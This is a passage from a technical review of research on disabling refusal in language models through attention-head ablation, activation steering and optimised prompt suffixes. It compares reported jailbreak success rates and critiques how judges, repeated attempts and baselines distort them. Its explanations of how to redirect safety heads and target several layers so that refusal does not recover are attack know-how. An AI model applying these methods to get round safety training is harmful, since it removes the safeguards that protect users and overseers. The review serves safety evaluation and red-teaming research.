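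The paper also reports two different figures for the same model and benchmark, 92% in the main results and 96.8% in the controls. Its link for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model goes to the base version, not the one Meta trained to refuse. If the researchers used the base version, its success rate of up to 99% is weak evidence about safety training.

Srivastava and Panda compared removing heads with redirecting them. They switched off up to twenty of the heads that attended most to the system prompt and gave three models 50 harmful requests. With no heads switched off, Mistral-7B refused 39 of these, LLaMA-3-8B 49 and Gemma-2-9B all 50. Switching off heads turned at most one refusal per model into an answer, and switching off twenty had no more effect than switching off five.

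They then left every head on and added five tokens to the prompt, optimised to draw attention away from the system prompt in the layers where such heads were most common. In one example, the system prompt's share of a Mistral head's attention dropped from 74% to 10%. With the added tokens, Mistral answered 36% of 200 requests that it had previously refused, LLaMA-3 answered 30%, and Gemma answered only 1%. Srivastava and Panda point out that the relevant heads in Gemma are spread over more layers, which might make them harder to redirect together, but with only three models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Some defences try to spread safety over more heads through training.

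The next table compares the interventions. Success rates from different rows aren't directly comparable, because the requests and judges differ.

| Study | Models | Heads changed | Intervention | Reported success | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B | 8 | Pushes each head's output against refusal | 95.0%, 81.6% | Random heads: 4.0%, 10.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 3 | Strengthens continuation heads during a jailbreak | 64.2%, up from 16.0% | Safety heads strengthened: 4.4% |
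| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B | About half or more | Pushes outputs across a classifier's boundary | 81% to 91% | Heads chosen by probe accuracy: 75% to 88% |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Phi-3 14B, Llama-3.1-70B | 10 per attempt | Switches heads off and adds a vector | 86% to 99% | Random heads: 81.4%, against 96.8% (Phi-3) |
| Srivastava and Panda, removal | Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Up to 20 | Switches heads off | At most 1 refusal lost per model | Random heads: none lost |
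| Srivastava and Panda, redirection | The same three | All heads in the chosen layers | Draws attention to added text | 36%, 30%, 1% | No random added text |

### Whether removing a few heads disables refusal

Zhou and colleagues report that disabling a single head can greatly weaken a model's safety. Srivastava and Panda removed twenty heads and saw almost no change. They conclude that safety lies in how heads route attention and that the rest of the model makes up for a missing head. Both results could be correct, because the two studies chose their heads differently.

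Zhou and colleagues use a score to select heads whose removal makes refusal less likely, whereas Srivastava and Panda select heads that attend to the system prompt. Chat models can refuse without a system prompt, so the heads that attend to it may not be essential. Removing them is therefore a weak test of whether refusal depends on a few heads, but it does show that heavy attention to safety instructions is a poor guide to which heads a model needs.

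The two studies also measure different outcomes. A probability-based score can show a large fall in the chance of refusal even if the model still refuses. A model that answers almost no harmful requests could also start answering several times as many and still refuse most of them. Srivastava and Panda count only replies that change from refusal to compliance, and they detect refusals by looking for stock phrases. They argue that this method can't inflate their success rates, but it would count a confused reply without a refusal phrase as compliance.

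The effect of switching off a head also depends on how close the model already is to answering. Suppose ten heads each add 1 unit towards refusal, and the model refuses when the total is above 4. Switching off five heads leaves 5 units, so the model still refuses. But if a jailbreak has already lowered the total to 5, switching off one head makes the model answer. This may be why Deng and colleagues saw clear effects from single heads. They switched heads off during a jailbreak that already worked on 16% to 58% of requests, whereas Srivastava and Panda used plain requests that the models nearly always refused.

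The same sum shows how redirection can succeed where removal fails. If five of the ten heads write $-1$ instead of 1, the total is 0 and the model answers. Srivastava and Panda explain their result in much the same way. Other parts of the model can compensate for a missing head, but a misdirected head adds a misleading signal that later layers process as usual.

Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the redirection targeted whole layers, not just the twenty heads they had removed, and the added tokens could affect every head in the model. In a pilot with ten requests, tokens optimised only to make Mistral comply, with no attention target, changed four refusals, as many as the attention-based tokens used in the main test. For LLaMA-3, they changed none, while the attention-based tokens changed three. The evidence that attention is the cause is therefore stronger for LLaMA-3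 than for Mistral, though ten requests are very few.

How researchers disable a head could also affect the result. Replacing its output with zeros has the same flaw as directional ablation, since the head's usual output on harmless text may not be zero. Flattening the attention weights makes the head copy equally from every token, so it still writes a blend of the whole prompt, which is closer to misdirecting the head than removing it. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts would be a fairer way to remove the head, but Srivastava and Panda leave that test to future work.

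The closest comparison is on Llama-3-8B, which lost one refusal in 49 when twenty heads that attend to the system prompt were removed, but answered 95% of requests when eight heads that attacks suppress were pushed below zero. The experiments differ in both the heads and the intervention, so either could explain the gap. Switching off Yin and colleagues' eight heads, without pushing them below zero, would help to separate the two explanations. If the model still refused, those heads could be used to override refusal but wouldn't be necessary for it. There is good evidence that manipulating a few heads can override refusal in two Llama models, but much weaker evidence that chat models in general need such heads to refuse.

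## Turning changes to activations into changes to the prompt

Probes, refusal directions and safety heads can all serve as targets for a prompt. Winninger and colleagues use a method they call subspace rerouting, which adds text to a harmful request and adjusts that text until the model's activations come close to a chosen region. They apply this method to all three targets on the same four models, so the results are easier to compare than those of separate papers.

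GCG aims only for a particular opening, and an opening isn't yet an answer. One Gemma reply to a GCG prompt began by announcing a hacking tutorial and refused in the next sentence. Subspace rerouting doesn't specify any words for the reply. It scores each candidate text by

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{text}) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k(h_k, E_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the activation at the $k$-th target layer, $E_k$ is the region wanted there, $d_k$ measures how far the activation is from that region, and $\alpha_k$ sets how much the layer counts. A lower total means that the activations are closer to their targets. The computation can stop at the last target layer, and the model doesn't have to write a reply.

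In the main tests, the added text came after the request, so it left the activations of the harmful words unchanged. It could affect only the information that later tokens, including the last one, drew from those words.

### What counts as close

When the target comes from a probe, the distance is the probe's own loss:

$$d = -\ln\big(1 - P(\text{refusal})\big)$$

In the running example, the probe gives the activation $(3, 4)$ a score of 3.8, which makes the distance 3.82. On the boundary the distance is 0.69, and at a score of $-2$ it is 0.13. Because the distance keeps shrinking beyond the boundary, minimizing it favors prompts that cross with some margin, but this effect soon becomes weak. The probe's output must be the probability that a prompt is harmful. The paper describes it as the probability that a prompt is harmless, but then its formula would push prompts towards refusal.

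The steering version imitates an intervention that rescales the component along the refusal direction:

$$h' = h + a\,(r \cdot h)\,r$$

This multiplies the component by $1 + a$. The search then looks for text that gives the activation the same component without any intervention. If $h_0$ is the activation of the request alone and $h$ the activation with the added text, the distance is

$$d = \big((1 + a)\, r \cdot h_0 - r \cdot h\big)^2$$

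For $h_0 = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, the original component along $r$ is 3. A coefficient of $-1$ sets the target at 0, $-2$ sets it at $-3$, and $-3$ sets it at $-6$. A second term penalises changes at right angles to $r$, but the researchers found it contributed little.

Under the paper's formula, a coefficient of 0 leaves the activation unchanged and $-1$ removes the component, so the $-2$ that the researchers used for run-time steering reverses it. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives 0 as the value that removes the component, which could mislead anyone comparing these coefficients with directional ablation.

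For attention heads, Winninger and colleagues tried two distances. The first falls as the last token gives a larger share of its attention to the added text. The second is the length of the heads' output vectors. Added text can shorten these vectors by shifting a head's attention to tokens from which it copies little, though it can't bring all of the head's attention weights to zero. The published success rates come from the second distance, which worked slightly better but took longer.

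That choice may have limited the attack. An output's length can't go below zero, so at best the attack has the same effect as switching the head off. A misdirected head can weaken refusal more than a missing one, as in the earlier example where it wrote $-1.3$ units along the refusal direction. Winninger and colleagues found that cutting off a head wasn't enough to jailbreak the models they tested. The length also reflects everything the head writes, including output unrelated to refusal.

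### Success rates on four small models

The researchers placed the added text after requests from AdvBench. The probe and steering versions targeted two to five layers, depending on the model's size, and the attention version targeted four heads. The table shows the share of requests that each method got the model to answer.

| Model | Probes | Steering | Attention | GCG | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
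| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94%\*\* | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14%\* | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28%\* | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34%\* | 53% | 0% |

A single star marks a rate based on several attempts per request, so the rate for one attempt would be lower. For example, a method that succeeds on 5% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts on about 40% of requests.

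The double star marks a result that Winninger and colleagues discard. On Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well as targeting the supposed safety heads, so almost any added text may be enough to jailbreak the model. Qwen also answered 12% of the requests with nothing added. If almost any added text works, the success rates of 91% and 95% in the rest of Qwen's row are only weak evidence that probes or refusal directions are useful.

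GCG's 53% for Gemma should also carry a star, because a separate table in the paper shows that it is the success rate after ten attempts. A single attempt succeeded 20% of the time. If the steering version's 54% comes from single attempts, as its missing star implies, it is well ahead of GCG. The 0% for Llama 3.2 3B comes from only 24 GCG attempts, and a method with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 24 about 8% of the time.

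On every model except Qwen, probes beat steering by 30 to 40 percentage points, and steering beat attention even though attention had more attempts. The gaps are too wide to be due to chance unless the samples were tiny, but the table doesn't give sample sizes. All four models are small, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

The attention target was weak, so its low figures don't show that heads matter little for refusal. The target may also have been too narrow. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) measures how much each part of a prompt contributes to the template tokens just before the reply. In the later layers, successful GCG text dominated these tokens, contributing over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, while the influence of the request faded. Diverting four heads may have a much smaller effect. Even where the attention version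 succeeded, the cause is uncertain, because text aimed at a single head also changed what other heads did.

Subspace rerouting was also much faster than GCG. On Llama 3.2 1B, the paper reports 0.3 minutes per attempt for the probe version and 94 minutes for GCG, which makes the probe version about 300 times faster. The paper's timing table lists 5,610 minutes for GCG, but that figure is almost certainly in seconds, since 94 minutes is 5,640 seconds.

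### Why one target layer was not enough

Winninger and colleagues varied the number of target layers for the probe version on Llama 3.2 1B, using a very short added text.

| Target layers | Success rate | Verdict of the probes between and after the targets |
|---|---|---|
| One, fairly early | 0% | Harmless at the target, then quickly harmful again |
| Two, one early and one late | 54% | In successful attempts, about 60% harmless until the late target raised it |
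| Three, spread through the model | 100% | Close to 100% harmless from the first target to the end |

With one target layer, the search succeeded in making the probe at that layer classify the request as harmless. Probes at later layers classified it as harmful again, and the model refused every time. In the failed attempts with two target layers, the classification also returned to harmful between those layers.

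Later layers can restore refusal because the harmful words are still in the prompt and attention heads in every layer can attend to them. Suppose the added text lowers the last token's component along the refusal direction to $-1$ at an early layer, and each of four later layers then adds 1 unit. The component ends at 3, and the model refuses. If the text also makes heads in those later layers attend less to the harmful words, so that each layer adds only 0.2 units, the component ends at $-0.2$. A target at an early layer rewards the search only for the first drop, while targets spread through the model also reward it for keeping the later additions small.

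In a different account, refusal takes a stable form only in the later part of the model, and changes made before that don't last. The two accounts are compatible, because the stable refusal directions found in the last third of the layers could result from many heads adding to the same component. An early probe might also respond mainly to particular words, in which case crossing its boundary would change little of what later layers use.

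The experiment changed the number of targets and their positions together, so it can't show which mattered more. It didn't include the obvious comparison, a single late target. If that had worked as well as three targets, the early layers would be useful only for making the search easier. Winninger and colleagues report that early targets were the quickest to reach and helped the search with later ones, but they say they compared too few strategies to draw a conclusion. The 100% result also needs some caution because the probe version reached 88% on the same model in the main results, so the layer experiment may have used fewer or easier requests.

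### Added text compared with run-time steering

To compare changing the prompt with changing the activations directly, Winninger and colleagues ran 60 harmful requests through Llama 3.2 1B in four ways: unchanged, with random tokens added, with text found by the steering version added, and with the activations steered at the four layers that text had targeted. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations and that layer's refusal direction.

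With run-time steering, the similarity drifted back to positive between the steered layers, as described earlier. With the optimised text, it stayed negative from the first targeted layer onwards, including at layers the search had not targeted. Random tokens had no comparable effect, so extra length can't explain the result.

The comparison favours the text in two ways. The search aimed for a coefficient of $-3$, while run-time steering used $-2$. More importantly, the researchers included only texts that had succeeded as jailbreaks, but did not filter the run-time steering by success. When the activations returned to the refusal side after a text, the jailbreak would usually have failed, so the researchers would have excluded that text before measuring it.

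Winninger and colleagues suggest that steering produces activations no prompt could produce, and that later layers correct them. They compared the distribution of activations in each run with that of the plain requests. The optimised text changed the distribution about as much as random text did, while steering changed it more, especially in the later layers. This supports the claim that steered activations are unusual, but not that later layers move them back *because* they are unusual. In a two-dimensional plot, the steered activations remained a separate cluster to the end of the model, which is evidence against a general return to normal. However, the last steering step came late enough to keep them apart. Attention heads that keep copying from the harmful words would explain the return without any special correction.

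*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) finds something like correction in models that researchers steered off topic. The models sometimes returned to the subject partway through a reply. Features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic stretch as in ordinary replies. But this happened over the course of a written reply, not from one layer to the next, and it didn't involve refusal.

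The return to refusal also seems to conflict with the work on margins by Piras and colleagues, where one fixed shift kept a model complying throughout its reply. Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "lasting". Winninger and colleagues followed activations from layer to layer, while Piras and colleagues mostly followed them from one generated token to the next, using code that kept adding the shift to every new token.

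The matter is still unsettled, because Piras and colleagues have some evidence that the effect of steering persists in later layers. In their plot for Phi-4, the probe that rated the generated tokens as compliant was several layers after the last steered one. They also write that later layers often inherit the effect of earlier steering.

Their steering method probably explains much of the difference. They shifted every layer in a continuous block, so the refusal component could not grow back between steered layers, whereas the Llama experiment steered four separate layers. They also chose the size of the push by testing which margins produced harmful answers. When a component is reversed, the size of the push depends on the size of the component, so an activation with a component of 0.5 moves only to $-0.5$, even if a trained probe places it deep in the refusal region. The size of the push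 does seem to matter, because plain ablation in the tests by Piras and colleagues left the generated tokens on the refusal side or fluctuating near the boundary.

The models also differed in size, with 1 billion parameters in one and about 15 billion in the other. Steering the same model at adjacent layers and at separated layers, with the same total shift, would show whether the gaps between layers are responsible. A fair comparison of steering with added text would also have to include the texts that failed.

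Winninger and colleagues propose using their method to test whether a prompt could naturally produce the same behaviour as a steering vector. If the search finds text that reproduces the vector's effect, such a prompt exists. They also suggest that if the search gets stuck, there may be no such prompt, but this is much weaker evidence, since a search can get stuck even when a suitable text exists.

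### Why probes did better than the refusal direction

The gap between the probe and steering versions is puzzling because the trained probes' weights pointed in nearly the same direction as $r$. Winninger and colleagues also call the result odd and suspect they chose a poor loss for the steering version.

The formulas support that suspicion. The probe's loss keeps falling as an activation moves further to the acceptance side, whereas the steering loss is lowest at one exact value and rises in either direction. If the target is $-6$, a component of $-8$ gets the same penalty as one of $-4$, although $-8$ lies further from refusal.

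The steering target also depends on the request's starting component. With a coefficient of $-3$, a request with a component of 1 gets a target of $-2$, while a request with a component of 5 gets a target of $-10$. The requests that align most strongly with refusal therefore have to be moved furthest, perhaps to values that no text can produce. If a harmful request had a negative component at some layer, its target would be on the refusal side.

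Small differences between the "nearly the same" directions could still account for some of the gap. Piras and colleagues found that trained probes classified test prompts more accurately than probes based on the mean difference. The advantage was moderate on Llama 3.2 3B, one of the four models here, and larger on a DeepSeek reasoning model. This is consistent with their attack succeeding less often when it used mean-difference probes.

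However, a direction that classifies prompts better isn't necessarily better for changing behaviour. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that the direction that best separated the two kinds of prompt was the least effective to ablate. This result is for ablation at the last layer and may not apply to added text, but it rules out accuracy as a general explanation.

Exchanging the losses would show whether the direction or the loss causes the gap. A probe with weights $r$ and no bias would combine the steering version's direction with the probe version's loss. If it matched the trained probes, the loss would explain the gap. Until someone runs that test, the loss is the better explanation, since the paper reports that the directions agree closely and the two losses clearly reward different things. The 35-point gap on Llama 3.2 1B is therefore poor evidence that probes locate refusal better than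 steering vectors do.

### Why the closest text could fail

In one run on Llama 3.2 1B, the search produced 160 candidate texts for a single request, and 92 of them succeeded. The text with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed with a judge score of 1, and the text with the best score had a loss of 0.11.

The difference between these losses is small. If they come from a single probe, they correspond to harmless probabilities of about 93% and 90%. If they are sums over several probes, the typical probability at each layer is higher. Both texts had moved the request well inside the acceptance region, and a gap of 3 percentage points in a probe's output is unlikely to predict which one gets an answer. The loss can help the search reach the region and still be useless for ranking texts already inside it.

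A low total can also hide a failure at one point. *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports this for GCG, whose loss covers a whole target sentence. Lower losses made success more likely, but some low-loss texts failed because the first word of the reply was still a refusal. In subspace rerouting, a low sum could similarly hide one layer where the request remains near the boundary, and the sum doesn't directly measure what happens after the target layers.

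A search that optimizes against a probe also tends to find the probe's mistakes. The candidate with the lowest loss may score well because of features that affect the probe's output but not the model's. Even measurements along the refusal direction have this limit. *Furina* (2026) suppressed alignment with that direction in the last layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that this did not consistently make jailbreaks more successful. It had almost no effect on the prompts that reworded the request most heavily.

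A text can also get very close to the harmless prompts in a simpler way, by making the request harmless. The model would then have no reason to refuse, but it wouldn't give a harmful answer either, so a judge would rightly count the attack as a failure. The paper doesn't say whether the lowest-loss text failed in this way. The example covers only one request and one run, so it shows that a text can get close to the harmless prompts and still fail, but not how often this happens.

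### Answers that drift to harmless topics

Winninger and colleagues report that a large proportion of attacks made the request harmless, so the model answered a different question. Llama responded to nearly all their requests about bombs with recipes for cakes with an "explosion" of flavours. In another case, a question about committing mail fraud became one about how fraud affects the performance of mail servers.

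The problem arose when the added text came before the request or was almost as long as the request, because it changed the context of the whole prompt. But the target allows drift however long the added text is. A probe's distance depends only on its score, and very different activations can have the same score. The probe in the running example, with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a bias of $-1$, gives both $(-3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ a score of $-1$, although these vectors are opposites. The search therefore does not favor an activation that still represents a bomb over one that represents a cake.

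The second term in the steering loss penalises changes in everything except the refusal component, which should guard against this, but it made little difference in practice. Any added text changes much of the activation, so a penalty on every change is probably too general to protect the topic in particular.

Some of the successful texts also worked partly through their meaning. About 30% of the very short additions on Llama 3.2 1B formed nearly sensible phrases, even though the search started from random tokens and was not set up to produce readable text. Some placed the request in a story or a simulation, and others asked for a lawful or responsible approach. In these cases, the activations may have moved towards acceptance because the prompt read as less harmful. The model sometimes still gave the harmful answer and sometimes answered the milder question instead.

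Winninger and colleagues expect more precise target regions to reduce the drift. Winninger's later *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* finds multi-dimensional regions within seconds, but it evaluates them by ablation. Even a better description of refusal might not be enough, because the cake recipes were already on the correct side of the boundary. To keep the model on the original subject, the target would also have to represent what the user asked for.

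## What a reported success rate measures

A judge that checks only for refusals would count Llama's cake recipes as successful attacks, but one that checks whether the reply helps anyone build a bomb would not. The two success rates would be very different even though the model wrote the same text.

Papers use different methods at every step, from choosing the requests to scoring the replies, so their reported success rates usually measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare this to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. Their formal analysis covers attacks through the prompt, but most of the same difficulties arise when researchers steer activations.

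### Which requests the rate covers

A success rate is an average over a set of requests, and some sets are much harder than others. When Piras and colleagues ablated one direction in Gemma3-12B, the model answered 66.7% of HarmBench requests, 90.2% of WildJailbreak prompts and 6.7% of a set of Italian prompts. The Italian rate may be lower partly because the judge scored machine translations of the replies.

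Some requests labelled harmful are not. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests, each meant to break AI companies' usage policies. One asks about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Models in the original evaluation answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any attack, so the success rate of an attack tested on this set includes many answers that the model would have given anyway.

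The success rate also depends on whether researchers count requests that the model answers without an attack. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 requests without an attack, and an attack then succeeds on half of the other 70. The success rate is 65% if all the requests count, and 50% if only the refused ones do.

### Keywords, classifiers and graders

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a success. Winninger and colleagues use this check only as a first filter. In their Gemma example, the model announced a hacking tutorial and then refused. A check of only the first few words would count that reply as a success. Searching the whole reply would catch the refusal, but would still count a change of subject or nonsense as a success.

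Trained classifiers are language models fine-tuned to label text as harmful or safe. Winninger and colleagues found that their classifier made both kinds of error. It flagged a reply about hacking a bank as harmful, but the reply was a mock computer program with dramatic messages, and placeholders instead of working parts. It labeled another reply safe even though it contained a plan for the harmful goal, perhaps because the text also promised advice on prevention.

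They therefore used a general-purpose language model as a grader, gave it a few scored examples, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. A grader can apply a more detailed definition of success than a keyword list can, but its verdicts depend on how researchers set it up. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that a grader's resistance to manipulation varies a good deal with its instructions and underlying model. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) report that the share of harmful replies a safety judge misses can rise by up to 24 percentage points after changes such as a different writing style.

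*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with human labels on replies from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many of the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which Piras and colleagues use for their main results, was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

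These figures probably make the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had first flagged as harmful. That excluded nearly all plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognise, and left the replies most likely to mislead a judge. It also excluded harmful replies that the first judge had missed.

The paper's counts also don't match its percentages. It lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper says that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased. If so, only about one in five flagged replies was harmful.

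Judge errors would do less damage to comparisons if they affected every model and attack equally. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each answer 50% of requests and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones for the first model, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second.

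Real judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks could also change a judge's errors, because a meaningless suffix may produce odd replies that the judge misclassifies. In another study they discuss, a judge flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker.

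### What the judge has to find, and how far it reads

A success rate depends on how the study defines success, even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the reply was useful to someone with the harmful goal. The mock bank program could well succeed by the first standard and fail by the second. The first standard suits research on what makes a model refuse, but a claim about real danger needs the second.

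Reply length matters because a model can change course after the part the judge reads, which is the first 32 tokens in the test by Deng and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the HarmBench developers' finding that measured success falls as models write longer replies, and suggest that the judge's error rate may vary with length.

Short extracts are even less reliable for reasoning models. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* warns that these models may refuse early and still produce harmful content thousands of tokens later, about 4,000 in the case of Qwen3 8B. A judge that read only the start would record a refusal. Other replies open with "Sure" and refuse later, so judging only the start of replies can raise or lower the measured success rate.

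For this reason the post used long replies and two graders, one lenient and one stricter, and reported the success rate as a range. The range shows how much the result depends on the grader, but the true rate may lie outside it if both graders make the same mistake.

### Several attempts at the same request

Many papers count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

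$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to question a published comparison on Llama-2 13B, in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method chose the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG had only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

They also tested repetition alone by sending each unaltered request to Llama-2 7B 50 times with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best dedicated attack in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% with about as many attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the 5-point gap means little. Still, any attack that gets 50 attempts should at least score higher than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

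Converting between the two kinds of rate is difficult because the formula assumes that every request is equally hard. On that assumption, GCG's 20% success rate for single attempts on Gemma 2 2B would rise to 89% after ten attempts, but Winninger and colleagues measured 53%. The attack must have worked easily on some requests and failed almost every time on others.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, an attack that never works would still score about 18% with ten attempts per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction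 is rough, because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to have at least one that is harmful.

### Sampling error

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests, with one attempt each. The usual approximate 95% interval is

$$0.80 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} = 0.80 \pm 0.078$$

or about 72% to 88%. If a rival attack succeeds on 70 of another 100 requests, the interval for the difference runs from about $-2$ to 22 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap. Testing both attacks on the same requests usually gives a more precise comparison, because researchers can then look at the requests on which the results differ.

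If the 80 successes are instead requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts, the interval stays the same but describes the success rate over ten attempts. If all the requests were equally difficult, a single attempt would succeed only about 15% of the time. If 80 of the requests succeeded on every attempt and the other 20 never did, the single-attempt rate would be 80%. The best-of-ten result is compatible with any single-attempt rate between 15% and 80%.

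The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For GCG's 0 successes in 24 attempts on Llama 3.2 3B, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas an exact calculation allows a true rate of up to about 14%. The formula also assumes the requests are independent. AdvBench contains near-duplicates, so 100 of its requests provide less information than 100 unrelated ones.

The margin printed with a success rate may show how much the result varies between runs, rather than the uncertainty from testing a limited number of requests. Piras and colleagues report a success rate of 87.4% for one of their methods on Llama-2 7B, with a margin of 1.25 points that appears to be the variation between two runs with different random seeds. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 159 requests, which would give a 95% interval of about 5 points either way.

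### Tuned and untuned baselines

Researchers usually tune their own method carefully and run older ones with default settings. Piras and colleagues chose the layers and margins for their attack through several hundred trials on each model, then ran a second comparison to check whether this tuning explained its lead. There they tuned the baselines too, using the same validation requests and judge, but only on four models where the baselines were already fairly strong. The baselines included promotion steering, which optimises a vector to make the model begin with an affirmative reply.

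| Method | All 15 models, main test | Four models, main test | Four models, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shift past the boundary | 92.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Seven directions removed | 63.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| One mean-difference direction removed | 47.3% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Concept-cone direction removed | 25.6% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Promotion steering | 8.8% | 7.2% | 13.9% |

The lead over the best baseline shrinks from 29 points to 11.5 because the researchers picked models on which the baselines do well. Tuning didn't narrow the gap. The method that removes seven directions had already been through a similar search in the main test, so its score didn't change. The score for the mean-difference direction also stayed the same, even after the researchers tried candidates from every layer.

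The second comparison therefore supports the new attack's advantage on those four models, where extra tuning barely helped the other methods. It doesn't show whether tuning would help on Llama-2 7B, GPT-OSS-20B or Phi-4, where mean-difference ablation almost always failed and a better choice of direction might matter most. But the size of the search doesn't seem to explain much of the attack's success. Across ten models, the first 50 trials of a 500-trial search reached 94% of the final validation score on average.

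The poor result for the concept-cone method is harder to explain. The method did worse here than mean-difference ablation, but *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues, who devised the method, found optimised directions more effective than the mean difference. Piras and colleagues tested only one direction from the cone, and they ran the released code with its default settings at the layer chosen for the mean-difference direction.

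The method's default settings are the most likely cause of its low score on Qwen2.5-32B, where it reached only 6.2%, compared with 87.4% for mean-difference ablation. It matched or beat mean-difference ablation on Llama 3.2 3B and Mixtral, and a search designed to remove refusal should rarely do so much worse than a simple average unless its settings don't suit the model. When the researchers tuned the layer and the balance between the search's objectives, the method's score on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 53.5% to 71.7%.

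But tuning lowered the score on Phi3.5-mini from 79.9% to 68.3%, perhaps because the best settings for the validation requests weren't the best for the test requests. The original paper may also have used different models, requests and judges, so the default settings may not explain the whole discrepancy. Xu and colleagues' method also did much worse when Chen and colleagues ran it.

### Loss of general ability

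An intervention that makes a model comply may also make it less competent, and a success rate alone does not measure this loss. The loss varies widely between models. With the single-shift attack of Piras and colleagues, Gemma3-12B lost less than 1 point on MMLU and about 1 point on ARC. Qwen2.5-32B lost 18 points on TruthfulQA, and a Mistral model trained to resist attacks on its activations lost 23 points on ARC.

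Such losses could lower the quality of the "successful" answers. For the Mistral model, the researchers read every reply that the judge had counted as a success and found the replies coherent and relevant, so broken text doesn't explain the success rate. But they don't report checking whether the instructions would work, and a model that gets more school science questions wrong may well make more mistakes in a harmful answer too.

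In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering as a way to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. They tested five methods on four models, and in 19 of the 20 combinations the MMLU score fell by no more than 8 points. In the remaining one, a vector trained directly on examples of compliant answers cut Qwen-7B's MMLU score from 62% to 33% and its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 19% to 2%. The model's text also became much less fluent. Yet its share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 88% to 93%, so the damaged model looked safer by that measure alone.

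Benchmarks of ordinary ability can also miss damage to safety, since a model can keep its scores and most of its ordinary refusals while becoming much easier to attack. In Llama-8B, the five methods lowered the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests by at most 10 points. When Goyal and Daumé put jailbreak prompts before such requests, the share fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%.

### Checklist for reading a reported rate

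Comparisons within one paper are usually safer than comparisons between papers, provided the researchers treated every method alike. These questions help to check both kinds:

- Which requests did the researchers use, and how many does the model answer without any attack?
- Did they exclude requests that the model already answered, or near-duplicates?
- Did a success require the absence of a refusal, an attempt to comply, or usable help?
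- Did people check the judge's verdicts on replies from this model under this attack, including replies that it marked as safe?
- How many attempts did each request get, and did the unattacked model get as many?
- How many tokens did the model write, and did the judge read them all?
- How many requests are behind the percentage, and does the printed margin reflect that number or only repeated runs?
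- Who tuned the rival methods, with how much effort, and on which models?
- Did the researchers measure general ability with the same intervention, at the same strength, that produced the success rate?

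## How much access to the model each method needs

Someone who only types into a company's chatbot can't use a steering method at all, even one that succeeds on 95% of requests in a laboratory. Steering changes the numbers inside the model, and the company controls those. How much of a threat a method poses therefore depends on what an attacker must be able to see or change, and at what stage. There are roughly six levels of access:

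- Text only: the attacker sends prompts and reads replies, like any user of a chatbot.
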